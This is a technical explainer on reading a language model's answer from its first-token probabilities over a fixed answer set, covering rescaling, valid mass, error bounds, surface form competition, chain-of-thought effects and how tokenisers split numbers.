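# Reading a language model's answer from its next-token probabilities over a fixed set of answers

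## What the readout is and what it is used for

A language model takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a unit of text such as a word, a part of a word or a single digit, and the probabilities together form the next-token distribution. When a question has a short list of allowed answers ("rate this from 1 to 5", "A, B, C or D?"), this distribution already contains something that looks like an answer before the model has written anything. Researchers often take the distribution at the first position of the reply, keep only the tokens that name an allowed answer, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and treat the result as the model's answer. This procedure is called the first-token readout.

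### From scores to probabilities

A model does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for every token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For a token *i* with logit $z_i$ and a vocabulary *V*:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

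Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would not change them. A token whose logit is 0.3 higher than another's is always about 1.35 times as likely.

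To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. It can make the draws more or less predictable by dividing every logit by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and readouts use that value unless a researcher chooses another.

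How to word the prompt also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so a researcher has to write a prompt that the answer would naturally continue. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", after which the researcher compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, so a researcher can ask it to reply with a single digit, but it may still open with "Sure" or "I would say". Some researchers therefore add a prefill, text placed at the start of the model's reply so that the answer should come next. One of Jurafsky and Martin's prompts offers the choices (P) and (N) and starts the reply with "I believe the best answer is: (", which makes anything other than a P or an N unlikely to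 follow.

### One readout, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to rate the clarity of a summary from 1 to 5. She writes a prompt containing the summary, the question and an instruction to reply with only the number. She runs the model once on this prompt and takes the logits at the first position of the reply. Her answer set, the fixed list of allowed answers, is the integers 1 to 5, so she keeps only the logits for those five tokens. The numbers below are invented.

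| First token of the reply | Logit | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.37 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 16.98 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.78 | 0.294 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 19.38 | 0.539 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 17.57 | 0.088 | 0.09 |
| All other tokens together | | 0.020 | |

The probabilities of the five digits add up to 0.98, which is the valid mass. The other 0.02 is on tokens such as "The" or "I", which the model might have used to start a sentence. Dividing each digit's probability by 0.98 gives the renormalised distribution in the last column.

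The researcher can report the top answer, the whole distribution or the expected score, depending on her purpose. The top answer is 4. The whole distribution also shows that 3 was a serious alternative and 1 was not. The expected score is the average of the digits weighted by the renormalised distribution, which is 1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.09 = 3.66. It is convenient, but it discards the shape of the distribution. A model that put about a third of the probability on 1 and two thirds on 5 would also score 3.66.

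A valid mass near one is realistic for a prompt like this. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight instruction-tuned models for ratings from 0 to 9 and told them to output only the number. The ten digits held 99.9% of the first-token probability on average, and at least 72% in every answer.

Many implementations never compute the middle column. They apply a softmax to the five kept logits alone, and this gives the same result. Write *A* for the answer set, *Z* for the softmax total over the whole vocabulary and *M* for the valid mass. Then $P(i) = e^{z_i}/Z$ and $M = \sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}/Z$, so

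$$\frac{P(i)}{M} = \frac{e^{z_i}/Z}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}/Z} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}$$

The total *Z* cancels, leaving a softmax over the answer set. But someone who looks at only five logits cannot tell whether the digits held 98% of the probability or 2%.

Two similar calculations give different results. The first applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) points out that this pushes the result towards equal shares when the probabilities are small. The distortion is already severe for the invented numbers in the table above, where the answer 4 would get a share of 28% instead of 55% and the answer 1 would get 16% instead of 1%. The second calculation divides each raw logit by the sum of the kept logits, which *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) lists as an alternative to the softmax. With the same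 invented numbers, every answer would get between 17% and 22%. Adding a constant to all the logits would also change these shares, even though it doesn't change the model's own probabilities.

### Scoring whole answers instead

Many answers are longer than one token. After the prompt "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a model should make "Charles" likely, and "Darwin" likely once "Charles" is in place. The probability of the full answer is the product of the two, and in general, for an answer *a* of *n* tokens after a question *q*,

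$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

A researcher can compute this without generating any text, by feeding the answer to the model and recording the probability of each token. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers this way, normalizing each token's probability over the whole vocabulary. The score then depends on the wording of the answer and doesn't involve option letters.

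Each further token multiplies the product by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A common correction is to take the *n*-th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities (*Inside-Out*, 2025, has the formula). *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) tested this method on 12,751 questions from Spanish healthcare exams. On the English version, Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option 54% of the time when the options were compared by geometric mean and 83% when it was prompted to write the option's number. The paper attributes the gap to scoring each option separately, which gives the model no chance to weigh the options against each other. A first-token readout of option labels avoids this weakness because the prompt lists all the options before the model answers.

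Reading only the first token has a different problem. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes that the first token's probability is only an upper bound on the probability of the complete answer, and that several answers may share a first token. For example, "Charles" could also lead to "Charles Dickens". As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping an answer's first-token probability only if the model, once given that token, goes on to produce the rest. Using single letters or digits as answers mostly avoids the problem, which is one reason researchers like them, but it returns for numbers that a model splits into several tokens.

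### Why researchers use it

The plainest reason to use a readout is that it takes one run of the model, while generating an answer of *T* tokens takes *T* runs, one after another. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model designed around this saving. Every option has a label exactly one token long, and the model answers several questions about the same text in a single run.

The saving is much larger for anyone who wants the whole distribution, because the alternative is to sample many replies and count them. With 20 samples, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.11, and reducing that to 0.01 would take roughly 2,500 samples. A readout gives the model's probabilities without sampling noise.

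The expected score also shows small differences. Suppose the model's renormalised distribution over 1 to 5 for a second summary is 0.01, 0.03, 0.12, 0.55 and 0.29. Greedy decoding would write 4 for both summaries, but their expected scores are 3.66 and 4.08. Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect on 32,000 ratings using entropy, which is higher the more evenly the ratings spread over the scale (at most 3.32 bits for ten values). The greedily chosen digits clustered on a few values, and their entropy was between 0.53 and 1.06 bits depending on the question. The expected scores, sorted into the same ten bins, had an entropy of 0.85 to 1.54 bits, about the same spread as digits drawn at random from the model but without the randomness.

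Most applications fall into four groups. In multiple-choice tests, the readout determines which option counts as the model's answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) applies a softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter. In survey research, the readout stands in for the answers of a group of people. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) keeps the valid option letters among the 20 most probable first tokens and rescales their probabilities. Researchers also use the readout when one model judges another's output. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade replies from 0 to 100 this way. In its example, a judge that puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34, the weighted average. In numeric self-reports, the model rates itself. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, ask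 how happy and how focused it is "right now".

### From label words to weighted ratings

The method grew out of text classification. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) turned classification into filling in a blank. To predict a Yelp review's star rating, one appends a phrase with a blank to the review and assigns a single word to each rating, from "terrible" for one star to "great" for five. The model scores these words for the blank, and a softmax over their scores alone gives a probability for each rating. This procedure has every part of the readout except the average, which a classifier doesn't need because it only picks the most probable label.

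*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. It used a model to grade machine-written summaries and dialogue, usually from 1 to 5, after the model had written its own list of evaluation steps. Taking the written digit as the grade worked badly because one digit, often 3, tended to dominate, and because the model gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. *G-Eval* therefore multiplied each possible score by its probability and added the results, which modestly improved rank correlation with human ratings. GPT-4 did not expose token probabilities at the time, so *G-Eval* estimated them by drawing 20 samples and counting how often each score appeared.

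Their formula multiplies each score by its probability without explicitly rescaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the same score but divides the sum by the valid mass. For the summary in the table, the two formulas give 3.59 and 3.66. This difference hardly matters, but it grows as the valid mass falls. The weighted rating has since been used for more than grading text. Martorell and Bianchi use it to read a model's rating of its own state, and they cite G-Eval as the precedent.

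### Four meanings of "faithful"

Whether a readout is accurate depends on what it is meant to represent, and researchers have used it to represent at least four different things. Suppose someone asks a model for a random digit from 0 to 9, and the readout puts 0.9 on the digit 7. If the model writes 7 nine times in ten, the readout accurately describes the model's behaviour. But it is badly wrong as an estimate of the odds in a fair draw, where every digit should have 0.1.

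The standard for the written answer, meaning the answer found in the full text the model generates, is what the model would produce over many sampled replies. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* defines its target this way, as the probability that a sampled generation yields a given answer as its complete response. A single reply is not enough to show whether the readout matches the written answer. In one of Martorell and Bianchi's examples, LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote 5 while its expected score was 5.29. The two are consistent because the expected score averages over all the digits the model might have written.

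The probability of a coin flip or die roll outcome can be calculated without the model, which gives a standard for checking the readout. A faithful readout matches that probability, whatever the model tends to write.

Matching human judgements can mean two things. Liu and colleagues wanted scores that correlate with people's ratings. *Seeing the Big through the Small* sets a stricter goal. When annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, the model's probability for each answer should match the share of annotators who chose it. Survey researchers likewise want the probabilities to match how answers are distributed across a whole population.

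A self-report about an internal state is judged against the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Martorell and Bianchi estimate such states with probes, which are directions in the activations that separate, for instance, happy from sad text. A self-report is faithful in this sense if it changes with the state it describes. A readout could reproduce the model's written ratings perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the written ratings may not track the state either.

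## What rescaling does to the probabilities

Dividing by the valid mass turns the probabilities of the allowed answers into conditional probabilities. The probability of one event given another is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of the second. Here the second event is that the reply opens with some token from the answer set *A*. A reply that opens with an allowed token *a* always belongs to that event, so

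$$\Pr(\text{first token is } a \mid \text{first token is in } A) = \frac{\Pr(\text{first token is } a)}{m}$$

where *m* is the valid mass. A researcher would get the same distribution by drawing first tokens from the model many times and throwing away every draw outside the answer set.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between allowed answers. If "4" was three times as likely as "3" before rescaling, it still is afterwards. Adding another answer to the list reduces each existing answer's share but doesn't change the ratios between them. Rescaling discards everything else, including the valid mass and whatever the model would have written if it had started with something other than an allowed answer. In an example from *JET*, two candidate answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25, as 0.6 and 0.2 would.

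### How large the error can be

The replies with other openings matter when the readout stands in for the written answer. Suppose for now that every reply ends up giving an answer from the set, and that a reply opening with an allowed token gives that token as its answer. From here on, *P* is the renormalised distribution, *R* is the distribution of answers among replies that open some other way, and *Q* is the distribution of answers over all replies. A share *m* of the replies follows *P* and the rest follow *R*:

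$$Q = mP + (1-m)R$$

Subtracting *P* from both sides gives $Q - P = (1-m)(R - P)$. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Since every difference carries the factor $1-m$,

$$TV(Q, P) = (1-m)\,TV(R, P) \le 1-m$$

The error in the expected score is likewise $1-m$ times the difference between the means of *R* and *P*. Both means lie on the scale, so the error is at most $1-m$ times the scale's width. In the summary-rating example, the valid mass is 0.98, so the readout is within 0.02 of the written-answer distribution and the expected score is within 0.08 of that distribution's mean.

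When the valid mass is smaller, rescaling can seriously distort the result. Suppose a model rates a text from 1 to 5 and starts half its replies with something other than a digit. Perhaps it tends to comment first when it has a complaint, so those replies mostly end in a low rating, which the rescaled probabilities leave out.

| Answer | First-token probability | Renormalised (*P*) | After other openings (*R*) | All replies (*Q*) |
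|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Other openings | 0.50 | | | |
| Mean | | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The readout gives a mean of 4.0 when the true mean is 3.1. The distance between *P* and *R* is 0.8, so the distance between *P* and *Q* is half that, 0.4. The readout also gets the top answer wrong, giving 4 when the model most often writes 2.

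*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple test for whether the top answer is safe. If the discarded mass is smaller than the gap between the two most probable allowed answers before rescaling, the top answer stays first even if all of that mass belongs to the runner-up. In the summary-rating example, the gap was 0.245 and the discarded mass was 0.02, so 4 was safe. Here the gap is 0.20 and the discarded mass is 0.50, so the test does not show that the top answer is safe.

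Suppose the first-token probabilities stay the same, but every reply that doesn't open with a digit is a refusal. The readout is then exactly right about the replies that contain a rating, whose mean is 4.0, but gives no information about the half that don't. This isn't an error for a researcher who would drop refusals from the data anyway, but a researcher who wants to know how the model responds to the question misses its most common response. If refusal counts as a separate outcome, *R* doesn't overlap with *P* and the distance reaches its maximum of 0.5. The digit probabilities are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to look at how the other replies continue.

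### Three conditions for matching the written answer

The first-token readout matches the written answer if the model always gives the answer that an allowed first token indicates, if the researcher has counted every spelling of each answer, and if the discarded probability is small or falls on tokens that lead to the same answers.

Commitment can fail even when the valid mass is 1. Suppose a model opens 40% of its replies with "3" and 60% with "5", but three quarters of the replies that open with "3" go on "3 reasons to give this a 5". The readout gives 3 a share of 40%, and the model actually gives that rating 10% of the time. The bound above doesn't cover this error because it took commitment for granted. If *P\** is the true distribution of answers among replies that open with an allowed token, the distance between *Q* and *P* can be as large as

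$$m\,TV(P^*, P) + (1-m)\,TV(R, P)$$

and a high valid mass only shrinks the second term. Letters have the same weakness. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes opened with "A" because it was about to write "A clever question!", and they had to leave that model's "A" out of their count of answer letters. With numbers, "1" may be the start of "17", a problem that the stop factor in the next section addresses. It is also possible to train commitment into a model. The editing method in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* fits the first-token probabilities to a target and separately pushes the probability of each answer's remaining tokens towards 1, so that the first token settles the answer.

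Missing spellings are harder to notice. Suppose a model writes "7" with probability 0.45, "8" with 0.30, and "8" preceded by a space with 0.25. A readout that counts only the bare digits reports 60% for 7 and 40% for 8, but the model's actual probabilities are 45% for 7 and 55% for 8. The uncounted spelling is part of the discarded mass, so the bound still holds (the distance is 0.15 and the bound is 0.25). If both digits had lost the same fraction of their probability, the ratio between them would not have changed. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for random integers and added up two spellings of each, with and without the leading space. He warns that counting only one gives a plausible but wrong result, and that the output doesn't show the mistake.

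Rescaling can also discard nearly all the probability. Guo and colleagues gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The models had to forecast how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including the question's instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and many models answered the question before giving a forecast. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five forecasts a combined probability of about five trillionths. When it was free to continue, the model wrote "A" and then "50".

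The readout still returned an ordinary-looking distribution over the five forecasts. Guo and colleagues tested whether these forecasts were useful by checking how well they separated questions that a reader model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. AUC averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models, no better than guessing, and rose to 0.62 with a prefill that began the forecast for the model.

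A readout can still be useful when the valid mass is tiny. The same paper examines a software tool that shows a model a question with a possible answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The tool reads the probability of the word "True", but the Qwen3 models usually put a letter there instead. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005. The rescaled share of "True" still separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.860. Comparing the letters A and B, which the models were far more likely to write, gave 0.857, so the discarded mass carried much the same information as the words. On exam questions, the words did better than the letters (0.660 against 0.563). The most probable letter there was often C or D, which answers the quoted exam question instead of the question about truth.

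### When the model reasons first

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the valid mass at the first position can be practically zero. When Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B for a random integer in its default mode, the marker that opens the model's reasoning had a probability of 0.99965 and the valid mass was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. In the formula above, *Q* is then practically equal to *R*, and *P* describes replies that the model almost never gives. Ansari instead measured the model with reasoning switched off, and noted that the results may not carry over to the default mode.

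With reasoning on, the probability of a final answer is an average over all the chains *c* that the model might write:

$$\Pr(a) = \sum_{c} \Pr(c)\,\Pr(a \mid c)$$

A readout without reasoning uses no chain. The more common design takes the readout at the end of one chain $c$, which measures $\Pr(a \mid c)$ for that chain alone. *JET* can generate a chain once per question and score every candidate answer after it. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, scores an answer after the question and one chain the model wrote. In *STEER-ME*, the economics benchmark of Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), models explain their reasoning before choosing an option.

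A readout taken after a single chain of thought can make a model look certain even when its answer varies from chain to chain. Suppose 60% of a model's chains support 4, and after one of these the model is 95% likely to write 4 and 5% likely to write 2. The other 40% support 2, with the odds reversed. Overall, the model writes 4 in 59% of replies (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) and 2 in 41%. But a readout after any single chain shows 95% for one answer or the other, because most of the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write, and that is settled by the end of the chain.

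The remedy is to sample several chains, take a readout after each and average the readouts. This takes almost as much compute as generating full replies and counting the answers, and the gain in precision can be small. In the example, the standard error with 20 chains is 0.099 for averaged readouts and 0.110 for counting. To get the share of each answer among replies that contain one, one has to average the original probabilities first and then rescale. If half the chains always lead to a 4, and the other half lead to a 2 one time in five and otherwise to a refusal, 83% of the replies that contain an answer give a 4. Averaging the rescaled readouts would instead give 50% for each answer.

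### Surface form competition

Spelling becomes a much bigger problem when the answers are phrases, because a model can express the same idea in many ways. The different wordings then compete for probability, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. Their example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which has the right meaning but isn't an option, and so rank "Whirlpool bath" below "Puddle". They report a similar effect when asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranks "U.S. of A." below both. Rescaling cannot repair this, because it preserves the ratios between the options' probabilities, which are already wrong.

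Their correction compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\Pr(a \mid \text{question})}{\Pr(a \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. For the bath question, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic prompt, and "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but its ratio is 10, while the ratio for "Whirlpool bath" is 400. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase in both contexts, so dividing one probability by the other cancels out its rarity.

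Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model, it had the best or tied-best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% with raw probabilities to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%, while averaging the log-probability per token gave 77%.

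It is less clear that competition between wordings explains the gains. The paper tests this by reversing questions about cause and effect. The original question compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because", and the reversed version compares how likely "the bar closed" is after each of them. Only one phrase now needs a score, so no wordings compete. All the serious scoring methods then performed identically, which the paper takes as evidence that competition had caused the difference. But this result was guaranteed, because with only one phrase the correction divides both scores by the same number. A more informative check is whether raw probabilities do better without the competition. The paper's results on this give the explanation only weak support, since reversing the questions raised the accuracy of raw probabilities for four of the eight models,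 lowered it for three and left it unchanged for one.

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that this kind of competition can involve at most the discarded mass, $1-m$, and that listing the options in the prompt removes most of that mass. With the options listed and two worked examples, competition could have changed an instruction-tuned model's top answer on at most 5% of questions. The correction always helped when the prompt left the options out, but it generally reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models they tested. It also penalises any answer to which the model assigns a high probability across many different questions.

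A more basic objection, for anyone who wants a distribution, is that dividing by the generic probabilities changes the ratios between the answers and gives scores that don't sum to one. The scores measure how much more likely the question makes each answer, which is a reasonable way to pick one, but they no longer estimate how often the model would write each answer.

Valid mass mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the answer format, so a high valid mass doesn't make the answers correct. In the same experiments, showing models only the answer options from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, raised the mass on the options from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question then raised the mass by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. For two of the three base models, prompts that raised the mass tended to lower accuracy.

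### Alternatives to rescaling

Each way of handling the discarded mass makes a different assumption about *R*, the answers that follow other openings. Rescaling assumes that *R* is the same as *P*. The table applies the main alternatives to the earlier example, in which half the replies opened with something other than a digit.

| Treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
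| Rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | | 4.0 |
| "Other" category | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Missing mass shared equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | 3.5 |
| What the model writes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | 3.1 |

The simplest alternative to rescaling is to report each answer's original probability, which doesn't depend on which other answers are on the list. This can matter when researchers compare models of different sizes. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on how probability shifts among a few specific wrong options as well as on the right one.

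The drawback of an original probability is that it depends both on how strongly the model favors that answer over the others and on how likely the model is to answer in the expected form. In the true-or-false tool that Guo and colleagues examined, the original probability of "True" had an AUC of 0.473 on the trivia questions, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling raised it to 0.860. Original probabilities also distort averages. In the example, multiplying each digit by its original probability and adding the results gives 2.0, which is below every rating in the readout, because the calculation in effect scores all other replies as zero.

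An "other" category keeps the same probabilities but also shows the missing half. It requires no assumption about *R*, so it gives a range for the mean rather than a single value, from 2.5 if the other replies all end in 1 to 4.5 if they all end in 5. The range is wide because half the probability is missing, but it contains the true mean of 3.1. When some of the other replies are refusals, the range applies only if the researcher is willing to assign them a rating.

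Many researchers rescale but discard cases where the valid mass is too low. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes cases below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. Ansari's main analyses require only 0.10. If an allowed token commits the model to its answer, the 0.90 threshold guarantees that the readout is within 0.10 of the written-answer distribution. The 0.10 threshold guarantees only that the readout is within 0.90, which is a very weak guarantee about what the model writes. It does still exclude cases where the integers are a small minority of the replies.

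Raman and colleagues propose mixing the readout with a uniform distribution. Their concern is that rescaling makes a model look overconfident when it has put hardly any probability on the options. For an option *o* from a set of |*O*| options, with valid mass α and original probability *p(o)*, their formula is

$$\alpha \cdot p(o) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|O|}$$

The idea is sound, but the formula doesn't carry it out. The original probabilities add up to α, so the results add up to α² + 1 − α, which is less than one unless α is 0 or 1. In the example they add up to 0.75. The formula counts the valid mass twice, once inside *p(o)* and once as a multiplier. A proper mixture would use the rescaled probability *p(o)*/α, and the expression then simplifies to

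$$p(o) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|O|}$$

This adds an equal share of the missing mass to every option, as in the third row of the table. It assumes that replies with other openings are equally likely to end in any answer. This assumption is a cautious guess, and it brings the mean closer to the truth in the example, but there is no more evidence for it than for the assumption that *R* equals *P*.

Raman and colleagues then apply a softmax to make the results sum to one. This causes a larger distortion, because applying a softmax to probabilities instead of logits flattens them. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options, the mixture leaves the values at 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the softmax turns them into 48% for the chosen option and about 17% for each of the others. If the benchmark's code follows the paper's description, no model could appear more than 48% confident on a four-option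 question. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy is unaffected, but the benchmark's calibration scores, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, would be wrong.

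## How tokenisation changes numeric answers

Reading a number from its first token goes wrong when that token is only part of the number. Whether that happens depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Some tokenisers turn "10" into one token, but others split it into "1" followed by "0", so a model about to answer 10 can look the same at the first position as one about to answer 1.

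### How tokenisers split numbers

Most current tokenisers split numbers in one of two ways. A digit tokeniser gives each digit its own token, so "2026" takes four tokens. A chunking tokeniser cuts a run of digits into groups of up to three, so "2026" takes two. Chunking gives the model fewer tokens to process, but models with single-digit tokens did better at arithmetic in the controlled experiments that *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reviews.

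That paper lists Qwen and the early Llama models as using single digits, and the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models as having a token for every number of up to three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) adds Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 to the models that use single digits, and OLMo 2 to those that group digits. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, found three-digit groups in Phi-4. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports mostly single digits for Qwen3 and three-digit groups for Olmo 3, so recent versions of both have kept their earlier designs.

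| Design | Models | "10" | "100" | "1234567" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 1 · 0 | 1 · 0 · 0 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 |
| Groups of three from the left | Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Phi-4, OpenAI's open-weight GPT models | 10 | 100 | 123 · 456 · 7 |
| Groups of three from the right | Arcee Trinity Large | 10 | 100 | 1 · 234 · 567 |

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping digits in threes from the right, so that each three-digit token stands for a fixed place value, such as thousands. This helps with arithmetic but makes no difference to ratings, because a number below 1,000 forms a single group whether the grouping starts from the left or the right.

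Models in the same family can split numbers differently. The Phi model in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) splits "99" into separate digits, while Phi-4 keeps it whole. A three-digit rule also doesn't guarantee that every three-digit number has its own token. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "username12345", where the rule cuts the digits into "123" and "45", but the vocabulary has no token for "123", so the final split is "1", "23" and "45". It is safest to run the model's exact tokeniser on every number in the answer set.

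When a company keeps its tokeniser private, researchers can sometimes use token counts to infer how it splits text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used the token counter for two Claude models on the words "I ate" followed by longer and longer pieces of a 40-digit number. The count went up at the 1st, 4th, 7th and every third digit after that, as it would if the tokeniser grouped digits in threes from the left. This evidence is indirect, because the counter returns estimates and doesn't show where the boundaries fall. The splits could also change as the number grows.

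### The prefix problem on a scale from 1 to 10

Suppose a researcher asks for a rating from 1 to 10 from a model that tokenises each digit separately. The model's first token is "1" with probability 0.30, "7" with probability 0.40 and "8" with probability 0.30. After "1", it writes "0" with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. It always stops after "7", "8" or "10".

| Answer | First-token readout | Probability of the digits | Stop factor | Probability of the complete answer |
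|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 5.5 | | | 7.93 |

The first-token readout gives a mean of 5.5, but the model's ratings average 7.93. Each 10 counts as a 1, so the readout is too low by nine times the probability of a 10 (9 × 0.27 = 2.43). The error is largest for the texts the model rates most highly, and a model that always answered 10 would appear to give the lowest rating every time. The problem isn't visible in the valid mass, because "1", "7" and "8" account for all the first-token probability.

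Adding "10" to the answer set is not enough to fix this, because the 0.30 for "1" already includes the 0.27 for the sequence "1", "0". The four values add up to 1.27, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a mean of 6.46. To separate 1 from 10, the researcher needs the probability that the model writes "1" and then ends its answer. Calculating this requires the stop factor, which is the probability that the answer ends right after a given token sequence.

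### Counting complete answers

Ansari, in his study of random integers, calculates the probability of each complete answer. For a number *n* and a prompt *q*, let $S_n$ be the set of spellings to count. Each spelling *s* is a sequence of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, and stop(*s*) is the stop factor after it. Then

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} \text{stop}(s) \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(s_t \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

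The product is the usual probability of an answer with several tokens. Multiplying it by the stop factor gives the probability that the answer also ends there, so no reply can count towards two numbers. The sum adds the probabilities of the different spellings of the same number. The valid mass is now the total of *P(n)* over the allowed numbers, and dividing each *P(n)* by it gives the renormalised distribution.

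"Stop" has to cover every way a model normally ends an answer. Ansari adds up the probabilities of the end-of-sequence token, any markers that end a chat turn, a line break and a double line break. The line breaks matter most for base models, which continue a list of questions and answers and so end each answer by starting a new line. An instruction-tuned model might write "7", start a new line and then explain its choice, and this rule would count the 7 as complete. That is reasonable if the explanation does not change the answer, but it raises the valid mass, and it can favour some numbers if the model is more likely to start a new line after them. Ansari did not test how the results change without the line breaks.

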